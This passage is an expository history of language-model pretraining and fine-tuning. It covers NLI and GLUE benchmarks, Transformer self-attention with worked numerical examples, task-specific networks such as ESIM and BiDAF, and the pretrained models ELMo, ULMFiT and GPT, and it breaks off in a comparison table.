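# Transformer pretraining and fine-tuning: BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and the replacement of task-specific networks on language benchmarks

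## The tasks, the benchmarks and the Transformer encoder

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning builds a language-processing system in two stages. First, a neural network trains on a large amount of unlabelled text. Then it trains on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and all of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can change. Until 2018, the best systems on academic tests of language understanding were mostly networks with layers designed for a single kind of task. Between 2018 and 2020, pretrained and fine-tuned models replaced them on the main English benchmarks. The turning point was BERT, a model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that it set new best results on eleven tasks with only one output layer added for each. XLNet and RoBERTa followed in 2019 and scored higher still.

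All three models use the encoder half of the Transformer architecture, and researchers compared them largely on the same few datasets.

### Natural language inference

Much of this history turns on natural language inference (NLI), which older work calls textual entailment. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to label the relation between them. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it cannot be true, and *neutral* if the premise does not settle the matter. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrate the labels with one premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", and three hypotheses:

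- "There are animals outdoors" (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction)

These judgements follow ordinary reading rather than strict logic. Two dogs could run through a field while other pets sit on a couch, so the sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same animals at the same moment. Earlier datasets did not specify whether paired sentences described the same event. For example, "a boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic" only if there was just one boat. Bowman and colleagues addressed this by tying each pair of sentences to a single photograph.

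The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) pairs captions from an existing collection of photo captions with new ones written by about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Workers saw each caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This method produced the three labels in equal numbers and gave 570,152 pairs, of which 550,152 are for training. The entailment competitions that had run since 2005 had offered fewer than a thousand examples each. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) write in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* that the larger benchmarks that appeared after 2015, some with over 100,000 examples, made deep learning possible on such problems.

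Bowman and colleagues also checked the labels by giving about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers. They accepted a label if at least three of the five votes agreed. About 2% of pairs had no such majority, and only 58% were unanimous. A single worker's label matched the majority 89% of the time, which slightly overstates agreement because each worker's vote counts toward the majority. Agreement was unsurprisingly lowest on neutral, since people differ on how likely something must be before it is more than merely possible.

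Photo captions describe visible scenes in short sentences, so SNLI has little about time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built MultiNLI (MNLI) to fill this gap, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Their 387 workers followed nearly the same procedure as SNLI's, but the premises came from ten sources of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The 392,702 training pairs cover five of these genres, while the development and test sets cover all ten. *Matched* accuracy is measured on the five training genres and *mismatched* accuracy on the other five. Mismatched accuracy shows how well a system handles new kinds of text, but not how well it handles hypotheses written in a different way. The workers who wrote the training and test hypotheses had similar instructions,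 and their writing habits leave cues to the label.

### GLUE and SQuAD

MNLI is the largest of the nine datasets in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark with a public leaderboard. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE from existing English datasets because most systems at the time handled only one task and did poorly on unfamiliar text. They included tasks with little training data because they expected networks trained from scratch on each task to eventually fall behind networks that shared knowledge across tasks. The training sizes below come from the *GLUE* dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine learning data and models.

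| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | a sentence from the linguistics literature | acceptable English or not | 8,551 |
| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 67,349 |
| MRPC | two sentences from the news | same meaning or not | 3,668 |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not | 363,846 |
| STS-B | two sentences | similarity, on a scale up to 5 | 5,749 |
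| MNLI | premise and hypothesis | entailment, neutral or contradiction | 392,702 |
| QNLI | a question and a Wikipedia sentence | whether the sentence holds the answer | 104,743 |
| RTE | premise and hypothesis | entailment or not | 2,490 |
| WNLI | a text with a pronoun, and a sentence that puts a noun in its place | entailment or not | 635 |

A typical WNLI item describes a pin pulled out of a carrot, after which "it had a hole", and the system must decide whether the carrot had the hole. The dataset is tiny, and it is also flawed because training and development examples sometimes share a hypothesis but have opposite labels, so a system that memorises the training examples gets the matching development examples wrong. None of the first baselines did better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1%. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of the average in their results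 table, so that average is not the official GLUE score. The other tasks' training sets range from about 2,500 pairs for RTE to about 392,000 for MNLI.

To enter the leaderboard, a researcher runs a system on the test inputs and uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, which scores them. The labels of several test sets have never been public, so developers choose their settings on a separate development (dev) set, whose labels they have. The same model can score differently on the dev and test sets, so one model's dev score is not comparable with another's test score.

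The official GLUE score is a plain average over the nine tasks. Most tasks use accuracy, the percentage of right answers. CoLA uses a correlation that is zero for uninformed guessing, because its two classes are unequal in size. Where a task has two measures, such as matched and mismatched accuracy on MNLI, the website averages those first. The best baseline of Wang and colleagues scored 33.6 on CoLA, 90.4 on SST-2, 81.2 on MRPC, 73.7 on QQP, 73.3 on STS-B, 74.3 on MNLI, 79.8 on QNLI, 58.9 on RTE and 65.1 on WNLI, for an average of 70.0. Every task has the same weight whatever its size, so WNLI, with 146 test questions, counts as much as QQP, with 390,965. One WNLI answer moves the overall score by nearly 0.08 points, so a handful of answers can account for a gap of a few tenths between two leaderboard entries.

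QNLI is adapted from SQuAD, a separate benchmark. Crowd workers wrote SQuAD's 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles and marked the answer to each in the text (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). A system has to mark the answer in the same way. For example, given a passage on the weather and asked what causes precipitation to fall, it should mark the word "gravity" in the passage.

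### From text to vectors

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system without recurrence. Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time, so information from an early word reaches a later one only through every step in between. In a Transformer, any word can draw on any other directly and the hardware can work on all positions at once, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The design has lasted, and the August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* has a chapter on Transformers, pretraining and text generation.

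The first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are usually whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical fragments. Single characters are also tokens, so the system can spell out new words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less".

Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that the network learns in training (768 in the smaller of BERT's two main versions). The network adds this vector to a second one that represents the token's position. Without the second vector, the network would treat "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" as the same unordered set of words.

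### Self-attention

Self-attention then updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. The network multiplies every vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors for each token, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update one token, it goes through the following steps:

1. It takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text, itself included. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) This gives one score per token.
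2. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The weights are then positive and add up to one.
4. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds up the results. The sum is the output for the token.

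If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one formula covers the whole text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to give more extreme scores. Without the division, a large d would make softmax put almost all the weight on one token, and the gradients, which the network uses to learn, would become extremely small.

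In an example with the three tokens "dogs chase cats" and invented vectors of length two, the query of "chase" is (1, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.28 | (1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | (0, 1) |
| cats | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.58 | (1, 1) |

The output for "chase" is 0.28 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.58 × (1, 1), or (0.86, 0.72). More than half the weight is on "cats". Without the division by √2, the weights would have been 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, which is more uneven even with only two dimensions. The network repeats the full calculation for "dogs" and "cats", each with its own query.

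A single set of attention weights averages everything together, so a Transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own three matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with queries and keys of length 64, joined the eight outputs end to end and passed them through one more learned matrix. A feed-forward layer, a small network that works on each token separately, then expands the token's vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original), applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back. The network adds each part's input to its output and rescales the sum, which keeps deep stacks trainable.

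Each layer consists of attention and a feed-forward network, and its output is the input to the next layer. The original encoder had six layers. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

None of these components is specific to one task. For NLI, Devlin and colleagues join the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, and ordinary self-attention relates the words of one to those of the other. Networks designed for sentence pairs commonly had separate components for comparing the two sentences.

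### Encoder and decoder

In the example above, "chase" drew on the word after it as well as the word before it. That makes the network an encoder. In a decoder each token may draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, and the sole change to the attention computation is a mask: before the softmax, the network sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. With the mask on, "chase" loses "cats", its weights become 0.67 for "dogs" and 0.33 for itself, and its output changes from (0.86, 0.72) to (0.67, 0.33). The output for "cats", the last token, stays as it was. Phuong and Hutter accordingly write a single attention procedure for both cases and pass it the mask as a setting. (This mask is separate from the hiding of words in the input text, by which BERT learns.)

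The original Transformer had both an encoder and a decoder, and its decoder contained an extra attention layer that drew on the encoder's output. BERT keeps only the encoder. OpenAI's GPT models keep only the decoder, without that extra layer. Their attention mask prevents each position from using later words, so they can generate text one token at a time. Devlin and colleagues made their smaller BERT the same size as the first GPT, so the two are nearly identical apart from the mask. BERT also adds to each token's vector a learned vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two sentences.

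An encoder of this sort has no parts designed for inference, sentiment or question answering, yet within two years it had overtaken networks that had such parts. This history raises the question of why one general network beat so many specialised ones. The possible causes are the architecture, the pretraining task, the amount of text and computation, and the fine-tuning. It also raises the question of what the scores measure. Wang and colleagues meant GLUE to reward understanding that goes beyond "superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs", and a high average is evidence of such understanding only if a model cannot earn it from superficial correspondences alone.

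## Networks designed for one task

Before BERT, the usual way to score well on natural language inference (NLI) was to design a network for comparing two sentences and train it on several hundred thousand labelled pairs. For example, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) was simpler than several of its rivals and more accurate than all of them. Chen, Ling and colleagues reported in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) that it reached 88.0% accuracy on the SNLI test set. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli wrote in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) that many of the best NLI systems were still variants of ESIM.

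### Word vectors

ESIM's word vectors are the only part of the network trained before the labelled pairs are used. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) showed that simple networks could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words of text in less than a day. Its skip-gram method, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) extended, trains a network to predict the words near a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. ESIM uses GloVe vectors, introduced in 2014, which are made by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together in a very large body of text and then fitting vectors to the counts.

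These vectors are *static*, meaning that a word has the same one in every sentence, which is a problem for words with several meanings. In *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) plotted the GloVe vectors of the months and found that "May" lay apart from the other eleven, which they attributed to its other meanings.

Static vectors also become outdated. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on newer text, partly because the 2014 vectors, trained on Wikipedia and newswire, had no entry for "covid". They argue that static vectors are still useful where computing power or data is scarce.

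### ESIM step by step

A static vector contains nothing about the sentence around the word, so ESIM's first layer is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, at each word. Learned gates control how much of the old memory it keeps, how much of the new word it adds and how much of the memory it outputs.

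ESIM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their outputs. Each word then has a vector of 600 numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. The network does this for the premise and the hypothesis separately, and only then compares them:

1. **Alignment scores.** For premise word i, with vector aᵢ, and hypothesis word j, with vector bⱼ, the score is the dot product eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ. The scores form a matrix with a row for each premise word and a column for each hypothesis word.
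2. **Soft matches.** A softmax along row i turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the hypothesis vectors is ãᵢ, the soft match of premise word i. A softmax down each column gives every hypothesis word its soft match in the premise.
3. **Comparison.** The network joins four vectors end to end: the word's own vector, its soft match, the difference aᵢ − ãᵢ, and the product of the two entry by entry. A small layer shrinks the resulting 2,400 numbers to 300.
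4. **Second LSTM.** Another two-way LSTM runs over these comparison vectors in sentence order, so that a mismatch at one word can affect how the network treats the next.
5. **Pooling.** Sentences differ in length, and the classifier needs an input of fixed size. For each sentence, the network takes the average and the maximum of every entry across the words, and joins the four resulting vectors.
6. **Classifier.** A small feed-forward network turns the result into probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

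The first two steps closely resemble self-attention, except that words are scored only against words in the other sentence, and there are no separate matrices for queries, keys and values.

In an example from Ghaeini and colleagues, the hypothesis "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" contradicts the premise "A kid is playing in the garden". To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation here uses only "kid" and "playing" from the premise and "kid" and "nap" from the hypothesis, with invented vectors of length three as the output of the first LSTM. "Kid" is (2, 0, 0) in both sentences, "playing" is (0, 2, 1) and "nap" is (0, 2, −1). The second entry could represent whether the word is an activity and the third how lively it is, although the entries of real vectors rarely have such clear meanings.

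| Premise word | Score with "kid" | Score with "nap" | Weights | Soft match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kid | 4 | 0 | 0.98, 0.02 | (1.96, 0.04, −0.02) | (0.04, −0.04, 0.02) |
| playing | 0 | 3 | 0.05, 0.95 | (0.09, 1.91, −0.95) | (−0.09, 0.09, 1.95) |

"Kid" aligns with its counterpart, and their difference is close to zero. "Playing" aligns with "nap", the only other activity, and their difference has one large entry, 1.95, where the two words conflict. The later layers can learn from many labelled pairs that such an entry usually means contradiction.

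Suppose the hypothesis is instead "A kid is having fun in the garden", which the premise entails, and "fun" has the same vector as "playing". The weight on "fun" is 0.99, close to the 0.95 on "nap", but the difference between the aligned vectors almost vanishes. The alignment determines which words are compared, and the label depends on the result of the comparison. Ghaeini and colleagues saw the same thing in a small trained ESIM. It correctly labelled three hypotheses with three different labels, although its alignment weights looked much alike for all three. The influence of each alignment score on the decision varied, however. For the nap sentence, the score linking "is playing" to "taking a nap" was among the most influential.

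### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one component of ESIM at a time and retraining the network. The SNLI test set has 9,824 usable pairs, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 98 pairs.

| Version of ESIM | SNLI test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0 |
| Feed-forward layer in place of the second LSTM | 87.3 |
| No soft matches for premise words | 87.2 |
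| Sum in place of average and maximum pooling | 87.1 |
| No difference or product | 87.0 |
| No soft matches for hypothesis words | 86.5 |
| Feed-forward layer in place of the first LSTM | 86.3 |

Removing any one part lowers the score by a statistically significant amount, but by 1.7 points at most. The first LSTM contributes the most, and it is also the part least specific to inference, since any language task could use a layer that puts words in context.

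*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) had already reported 86.3% with a network of about 380,000 weights, not counting word vectors, against ESIM's 4.3 million. The network has no LSTM. It aligns the static word vectors directly, compares each word with its soft match, adds up the comparisons and classifies the sum.

Parikh and colleagues argued that NLI often requires only matching parts of the two sentences. In the premise of their example, Bob is in his room but "cannot sleep" because of a thunderstorm outside. Fitting all of that into one vector would be hard, but matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to see that "Bob is awake" follows.

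The basic model ignores word order, so shuffling either sentence cannot change its answer, and it fails when order matters. From a sentence in which horses pull a carriage holding people and a dog, it wrongly concluded that the horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog. It also missed the contradiction between a woman closing her eyes and a woman having her eyes open, as did the two more complicated networks that Parikh and colleagues compared it with. A version with attention inside each sentence and a rough measure of the distance between words reached 86.8% accuracy. The basic model still came within two points of ESIM, which partly reflects the dataset, since most SNLI pairs must be decidable from which words appear.

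Chen and colleagues also took the opposite approach and added more linguistic structure. They built a version of ESIM with tree-LSTMs, which combine smaller phrases into larger ones by following a sentence's grammatical tree instead of its word order. Alone it scored 87.8%, slightly below ESIM. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gave 88.6%, the best SNLI result at the time. The average still scored 88.2% when they swapped in trees that simply merged neighbouring words, so syntax may account for 0.4 points of the result. The tree network took about 40 hours to train and ESIM about six.

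Lan and Xu (2018), in *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference*, rebuilt both networks and found an even smaller gain, from 87.0% to 87.1%. They tuned less and ran each model once, so a difference of a tenth of a point means little. The trees helped noticeably, however, on two sets of paraphrases from Twitter. Lan and Xu guess that this is because tweets contain stray fragments, such as an opening "ever wondered", which a tree can separate from the rest of the sentence.

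### BiDAF: the same idea for SQuAD

SQuAD calls for a different output, a stretch of text in a passage, and so for a different network. BiDAF (Bi-Directional Attention Flow), the model of Seo and colleagues, has six layers. The first two give each word a vector built from its letters and a GloVe vector, and the third is a two-way LSTM over the passage and the question separately. The fourth, the attention layer, computes a score for every pair of passage word and question word, much like ESIM's eᵢⱼ, and uses the scores in both directions:

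- Each passage word gets a soft match in the question, exactly as in ESIM.
- Each passage word also keeps its highest score with any question word. A softmax over these scores gives a single weighted sum of the passage, which represents the parts most relevant to the question, and the network copies it to every position.

Another LSTM, with two layers, then processes the passage with this information attached. For each passage word, the output layer computes the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. The network then outputs the span whose start and end probabilities have the highest product. For the question about what makes precipitation fall, both probabilities should be highest at "gravity".

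On the SQuAD test set, one BiDAF network gave exactly the right answer 68.0% of the time and scored 77.3 on F1, a measure that gives credit for partial overlap. Combining the answers of twelve copies raised these scores to 73.3% and 81.1, which beat every earlier entry on the leaderboard. The network was small, with about 2.6 million weights, and trained in about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Half of the 50 errors that Seo and colleagues examined were answers with the wrong boundaries, such as "1 to 7" where the expected answer was "articles 1 to 7".

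Their ablations on the dev set show larger effects than ESIM's. Exact matches fell from 67.7% to 57.2% without the soft matches in the question, and to 63.6% without the summary of the passage. The largest fall, to 55.5%, came from removing the GloVe vectors, the only part of the network trained on unlabelled text. This suggests that pretraining helped, but it does not isolate the value of pretraining, because the network without GloVe also had to recognise every word from its spelling.

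### The case for building in the task, and the costs

Both networks are based on the idea that the structure of the task should be built into the layers. Inference involves finding corresponding parts of two sentences and checking whether they agree, so ESIM has a layer that aligns the parts and features that compare them. (BERT later left this alignment to ordinary self-attention.) Lan and Xu describe a plan that most such networks shared: word vectors, a layer for context, a layer for interaction between the sentences, and a classifier. They expect the interaction layer to help because the relation between two sentences depends largely on the relations between their aligned parts.

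Networks that compare the words of two sentences did better on large inference datasets than networks that encode each sentence separately. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the best network of the second kind scored 84.6% on SNLI, well below ESIM and the decomposable model. Lan and Xu then ran five designs on eight datasets, because most of the original papers had reported on only one or two. The best design varied by dataset, so a designer could not know in advance which would work best on a new one. ESIM was best on SNLI and MNLI, but on the Quora questions it scored 85.0%, against 87.8% for a network with no interaction layer. On a small Twitter paraphrase set, a network that compares every pair of words in several ways had an F1 score of 65.6, against 52.0 for ESIM.

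A new kind of task also required new layers. ESIM aligns two sentences, so it has nothing to align in a single film review, and it has no way to mark an answer in a passage. Seo and colleagues, however, adapted BiDAF to a test of filling in missing names in news stories by changing little more than its output layer. They reused only the design, and trained the adapted network for about 60 hours on eight graphics processors.

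The more serious problem was that everything above the word vectors started from random values. ESIM's 4.3 million weights had to capture both how English words combine and what entailment is, using only the labelled pairs. Lan and Xu varied the amount of training data and found that more data still helped even at SNLI's full 550,000 pairs. What the network learned also transferred poorly between datasets. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on SNLI and got 86.7% on the SNLI test set. When they trained it on MNLI instead, it scored 60.7% on the same test set, although the task and the three labels were identical.

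Adding attention to task-specific networks helped least on small datasets. Wang and colleagues trained a separate LSTM network for each GLUE task, with and without an attention layer between the two sentences. On MNLI, the attention layer raised matched accuracy from 70.3% to 74.2%. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training pairs and where guessing gets about half the answers right, accuracy went from 52.8% to 51.9%, a difference well within chance. Wang and colleagues did not tune the settings for each task, so networks tuned for each task could probably have done somewhat better, but tuning would not have added training examples. When they trained one network on all nine tasks, sharing the LSTM layers, the version with attention reached 58.4% on RTE, while its accuracy on MNLI fell to 67.6%.

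## Pretrained language models before BERT: ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT

ESIM had to learn how words combine from its labelled pairs, but a network can learn much of this from unlabelled text by training as a *language model*, which predicts each word from the words before it. The right answer is the word that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

### Starting a classifier from a language model

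In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le used an LSTM to classify whole documents, but training from random weights was unstable. On IMDb, a set of film reviews averaging 241 words, enlarging the network made training break down even after careful tuning. So they first trained the LSTM on unlabelled text, either as a language model or as a *sequence autoencoder*, which compresses a text into a single vector and is trained to reproduce the text from it. In both cases they copied the word vectors and LSTM weights into a classifier and continued training all of them on the labelled reviews.

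The IMDb test error was 13.50% from random weights, 10.00% with only the word vectors pretrained, 7.64% from the language model and 7.24% from the autoencoder. The previous best was 7.42%. (The paper's text puts the language model at 8.98%, but its results table has 7.64%, which later work cites.)

A second experiment used one-sentence reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. Pretraining an autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews reduced the error from 20.3% to 16.7%, while word vectors trained on Amazon reviews gave 23.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from pretraining the recurrent layers. This also required a lot of text, since pretraining an autoencoder only on the small Rotten Tomatoes set left the error at 20.3%.

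*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) extended the idea to networks that turn one text into another, initializing the encoder and decoder from separate language models. But McCann, Bradbury and colleagues noted in *Learned in Translation* (2017) that most researchers still pretrained only the lowest layer. They used the outputs of a translation system's LSTM encoder as extra word vectors in task-specific networks. Unlike GloVe vectors, these depend on the sentence around the word.

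### ELMo: a language model as a source of word vectors

Translated text is much scarcer than plain text, so ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) gets its vectors from language models. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep contextualized word representations*. It uses two language models, each with two LSTM layers, trained on about 30 million sentences. The forward model predicts the next word, and the backward model reads the sentence in reverse and predicts the previous word. The models share the layer that builds a word's vector from its letters and the layer that outputs predictions, but they have separate LSTMs.

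In "She sat on the bank of the river", the forward model's vectors for "bank" depend on "She sat on the bank" and the backward model's on "bank of the river". ELMo joins the two end to end at each layer. With the vector built from letters, every word then has three vectors, h₀, h₁ and h₂, and ELMo combines them into one:

ELMo = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ come from a softmax, and γ scales the weighted sum. The task network learns all four values from its labelled examples, so each task has its own mixture. The language models' weights stay frozen.

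ELMo mixes the layers because they hold somewhat different information. A simple classifier identified parts of speech slightly better from the first LSTM layer than from the second (97.3% against 96.8%), while the second was better for distinguishing word senses (F1 of 69.0 against 67.4). GloVe's nearest neighbours of "play" are mostly about sport. With ELMo's language models, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball was another sporting "play", and in a sentence about Broadway it was a theatrical one.

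Adding ELMo to ESIM takes little work. Each word's ELMo vector is concatenated with its GloVe vector at the input of the first LSTM. A second ELMo vector, with its own weighted mixture of the language model's layers, is concatenated with that LSTM's output just before the alignment step. The rest of ESIM is unchanged, and its weights still start from random values. Peters, Neumann and colleagues added ELMo to five other task networks in much the same way and set a new best result on every task.

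| Task | Measure | Task network | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | F1 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| SNLI (ESIM) | accuracy | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | F1 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing) | average F1 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | F1 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Film reviews, five grades | accuracy | 51.4 | 54.7 |

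All figures are for the test sets. The gain was smallest on SNLI, where ESIM with ELMo classified about 69 more test pairs correctly than ESIM alone and scored only 0.1 points above Chen and colleagues' average of two networks. SNLI's large training set probably explains part of this, because ELMo helped most when there was little labeled data. In semantic role labeling, a network with ELMo trained on 1% of the data did about as well as one without ELMo trained on 10%.

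For most tasks, the researchers froze the language models only after training them for one more pass over the task's own text, ignoring the labels. On the SNLI dev set, ESIM scored 88.1% without ELMo, 88.9% with it and 89.5% after this extra pass. Nearly half of the gain came from adapting the language models to SNLI's photo captions. The extra pass made no real difference on film reviews.

### ULMFiT: how to fine-tune without forgetting

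With ELMo, the main network still had to be trained from scratch. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that fine-tuning a language model would work better but had not caught on because nobody knew how to do it well. Dai and Le's models had overfitted with 10,000 labelled examples and needed millions of documents from the same domain. Fine-tuning on a small labelled set can also quickly overwrite what a network learned in pretraining, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

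Their method, ULMFiT, uses an ordinary three-layer LSTM without attention and has three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The LSTM trains as a language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. **Adaptation.** It continues as a language model on the text of the target task, such as film reviews, without labels.
3. **Classification.** Two new layers on top output the label, and the whole network trains on the labelled examples.

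Three techniques protect the pretrained weights. The first is *discriminative learning rates*. The learning rate η sets the size of each change to the weights, and ULMFiT has a separate one for every layer:

θˡ ← θˡ − ηˡ ∇J, with ηˡ⁻¹ = ηˡ / 2.6

Here θˡ stands for the weights of layer l, and ∇J is the gradient of the error with respect to them. If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the next one down has 0.0038 and the one below that 0.0015. Lower layers change less because they hold more general information about language. The second technique varies the rates over time, raising them for roughly the first tenth of training and then lowering them slowly. The third is *gradual unfreezing*, in which only the last layer trains during the first pass over the data, and each later pass adds one more layer.

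Howard and Ruder reported lower test errors than the previous best on all six datasets they tried.

| Dataset | Task | Previous best (% error) | ULMFiT (% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews, two classes | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| TREC-6 | type of question | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| AG | topic of a news story | 6.57 | 5.01 |
| DBpedia | topic of an encyclopedia entry | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Yelp | business reviews, two classes | 2.64 | 2.16 |
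| Yelp | business reviews, five classes | 30.58 | 29.98 |

The TREC-6 difference is not statistically significant, since the test set has only 500 questions.

With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, plus 50,000 unlabelled ones for the adaptation stage, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels. When the adaptation stage used only the text of the 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained on ten times as many. Much of the saving in labels therefore depended on having plenty of unlabelled reviews.

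The ULMFiT ablations support gradual unfreezing less than the other techniques. On IMDb validation data, the error was 9.93% for a classifier trained from scratch, 6.87% with ordinary fine-tuning of all layers, 6.37% with gradual unfreezing alone, and 5.00% with the full method. On TREC-6 and AG, gradual unfreezing alone did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

All six tasks assign a label to a single text. Howard and Ruder thought that entailment and question answering, where parts of the input interact, might need new ways to pretrain and fine-tune.

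### GPT: one Transformer for many kinds of input

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues applied the same plan to such tasks with a Transformer. Their model, GPT, is a 12-layer decoder with vectors of 768 numbers. They trained it as a language model on BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books, in stretches of 512 tokens. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one sentence leads to the next. OpenAI reported that pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors.

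A language model trained on running text has no separate places for a premise and a hypothesis. Radford and colleagues solved this by rewriting the input as one sequence and leaving the network alone:

- For **inference**, the sequence is a start marker, the premise, a delimiter, the hypothesis and an end marker.
- For **similarity**, neither sentence comes first by nature, so the network processes both orders separately and adds the two resulting vectors.
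- For **multiple-choice questions**, each candidate answer gets its own sequence, with the passage and question in front, and a softmax compares the scores.

In a decoder, only the last token can draw on the whole input. The classifier therefore uses just the top-layer vector of the end marker, h, and a single new matrix W:

P(label) = softmax(hW)

For three-way inference, W has 768 × 3 = 2,304 weights, and the vectors for the three markers add another 2,304. All other weights start from their pretrained values, whereas ESIM with ELMo has to learn more than four million weights from scratch.

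GPT continues to predict the next token during fine-tuning, and its total loss is the classification loss plus 0.5 times the language-modelling loss. Radford and colleagues wrote that the extra loss helped the model generalise, but their ablation results are mixed. The average score across eight GLUE tasks was 74.7 with the extra loss and 75.0 without it. The extra loss improved scores on the three inference tasks and the Quora questions task, and lowered them on the other four.

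GPT beat the previous best on nine of twelve datasets. It scored 82.1% on matched MNLI, against 80.6% for an ensemble of three copies of a task-specific network, and 89.9% on SNLI, against 89.3% for an ensemble of five copies of ESIM with ELMo. On the small RTE dataset it scored 56.0%, below the 61.7% of an LSTM trained on several tasks at once. Copying more of the pretrained layers steadily raised accuracy on MNLI, so the benefit went well beyond word vectors. Scores fell when Radford and colleagues left out pretraining or replaced the Transformer with an LSTM.

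### Features for a network, or the network itself

ELMo uses *feature extraction*, in which the pretrained model's weights stay fixed and its outputs go into a separate network built for the task. GPT uses *fine-tuning*, in which the pretrained network becomes the task network, with a small output layer added, and all its weights continue to train.

With feature extraction, a researcher can compute the vectors once, store them and run many experiments that need little computation, using any architecture for the task. However, someone has to design that architecture and train it on the labelled data alone. Fine-tuning needs almost no design, but it produces a separate copy of a large network for every task.

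*To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared frozen pretrained models with fine-tuned ones. Matthew Peters had worked on ELMo and Sebastian Ruder on ULMFiT. For the frozen models, the comparison used ESIM as the task network on sentence pairs.

| Task (test set) | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT, frozen | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
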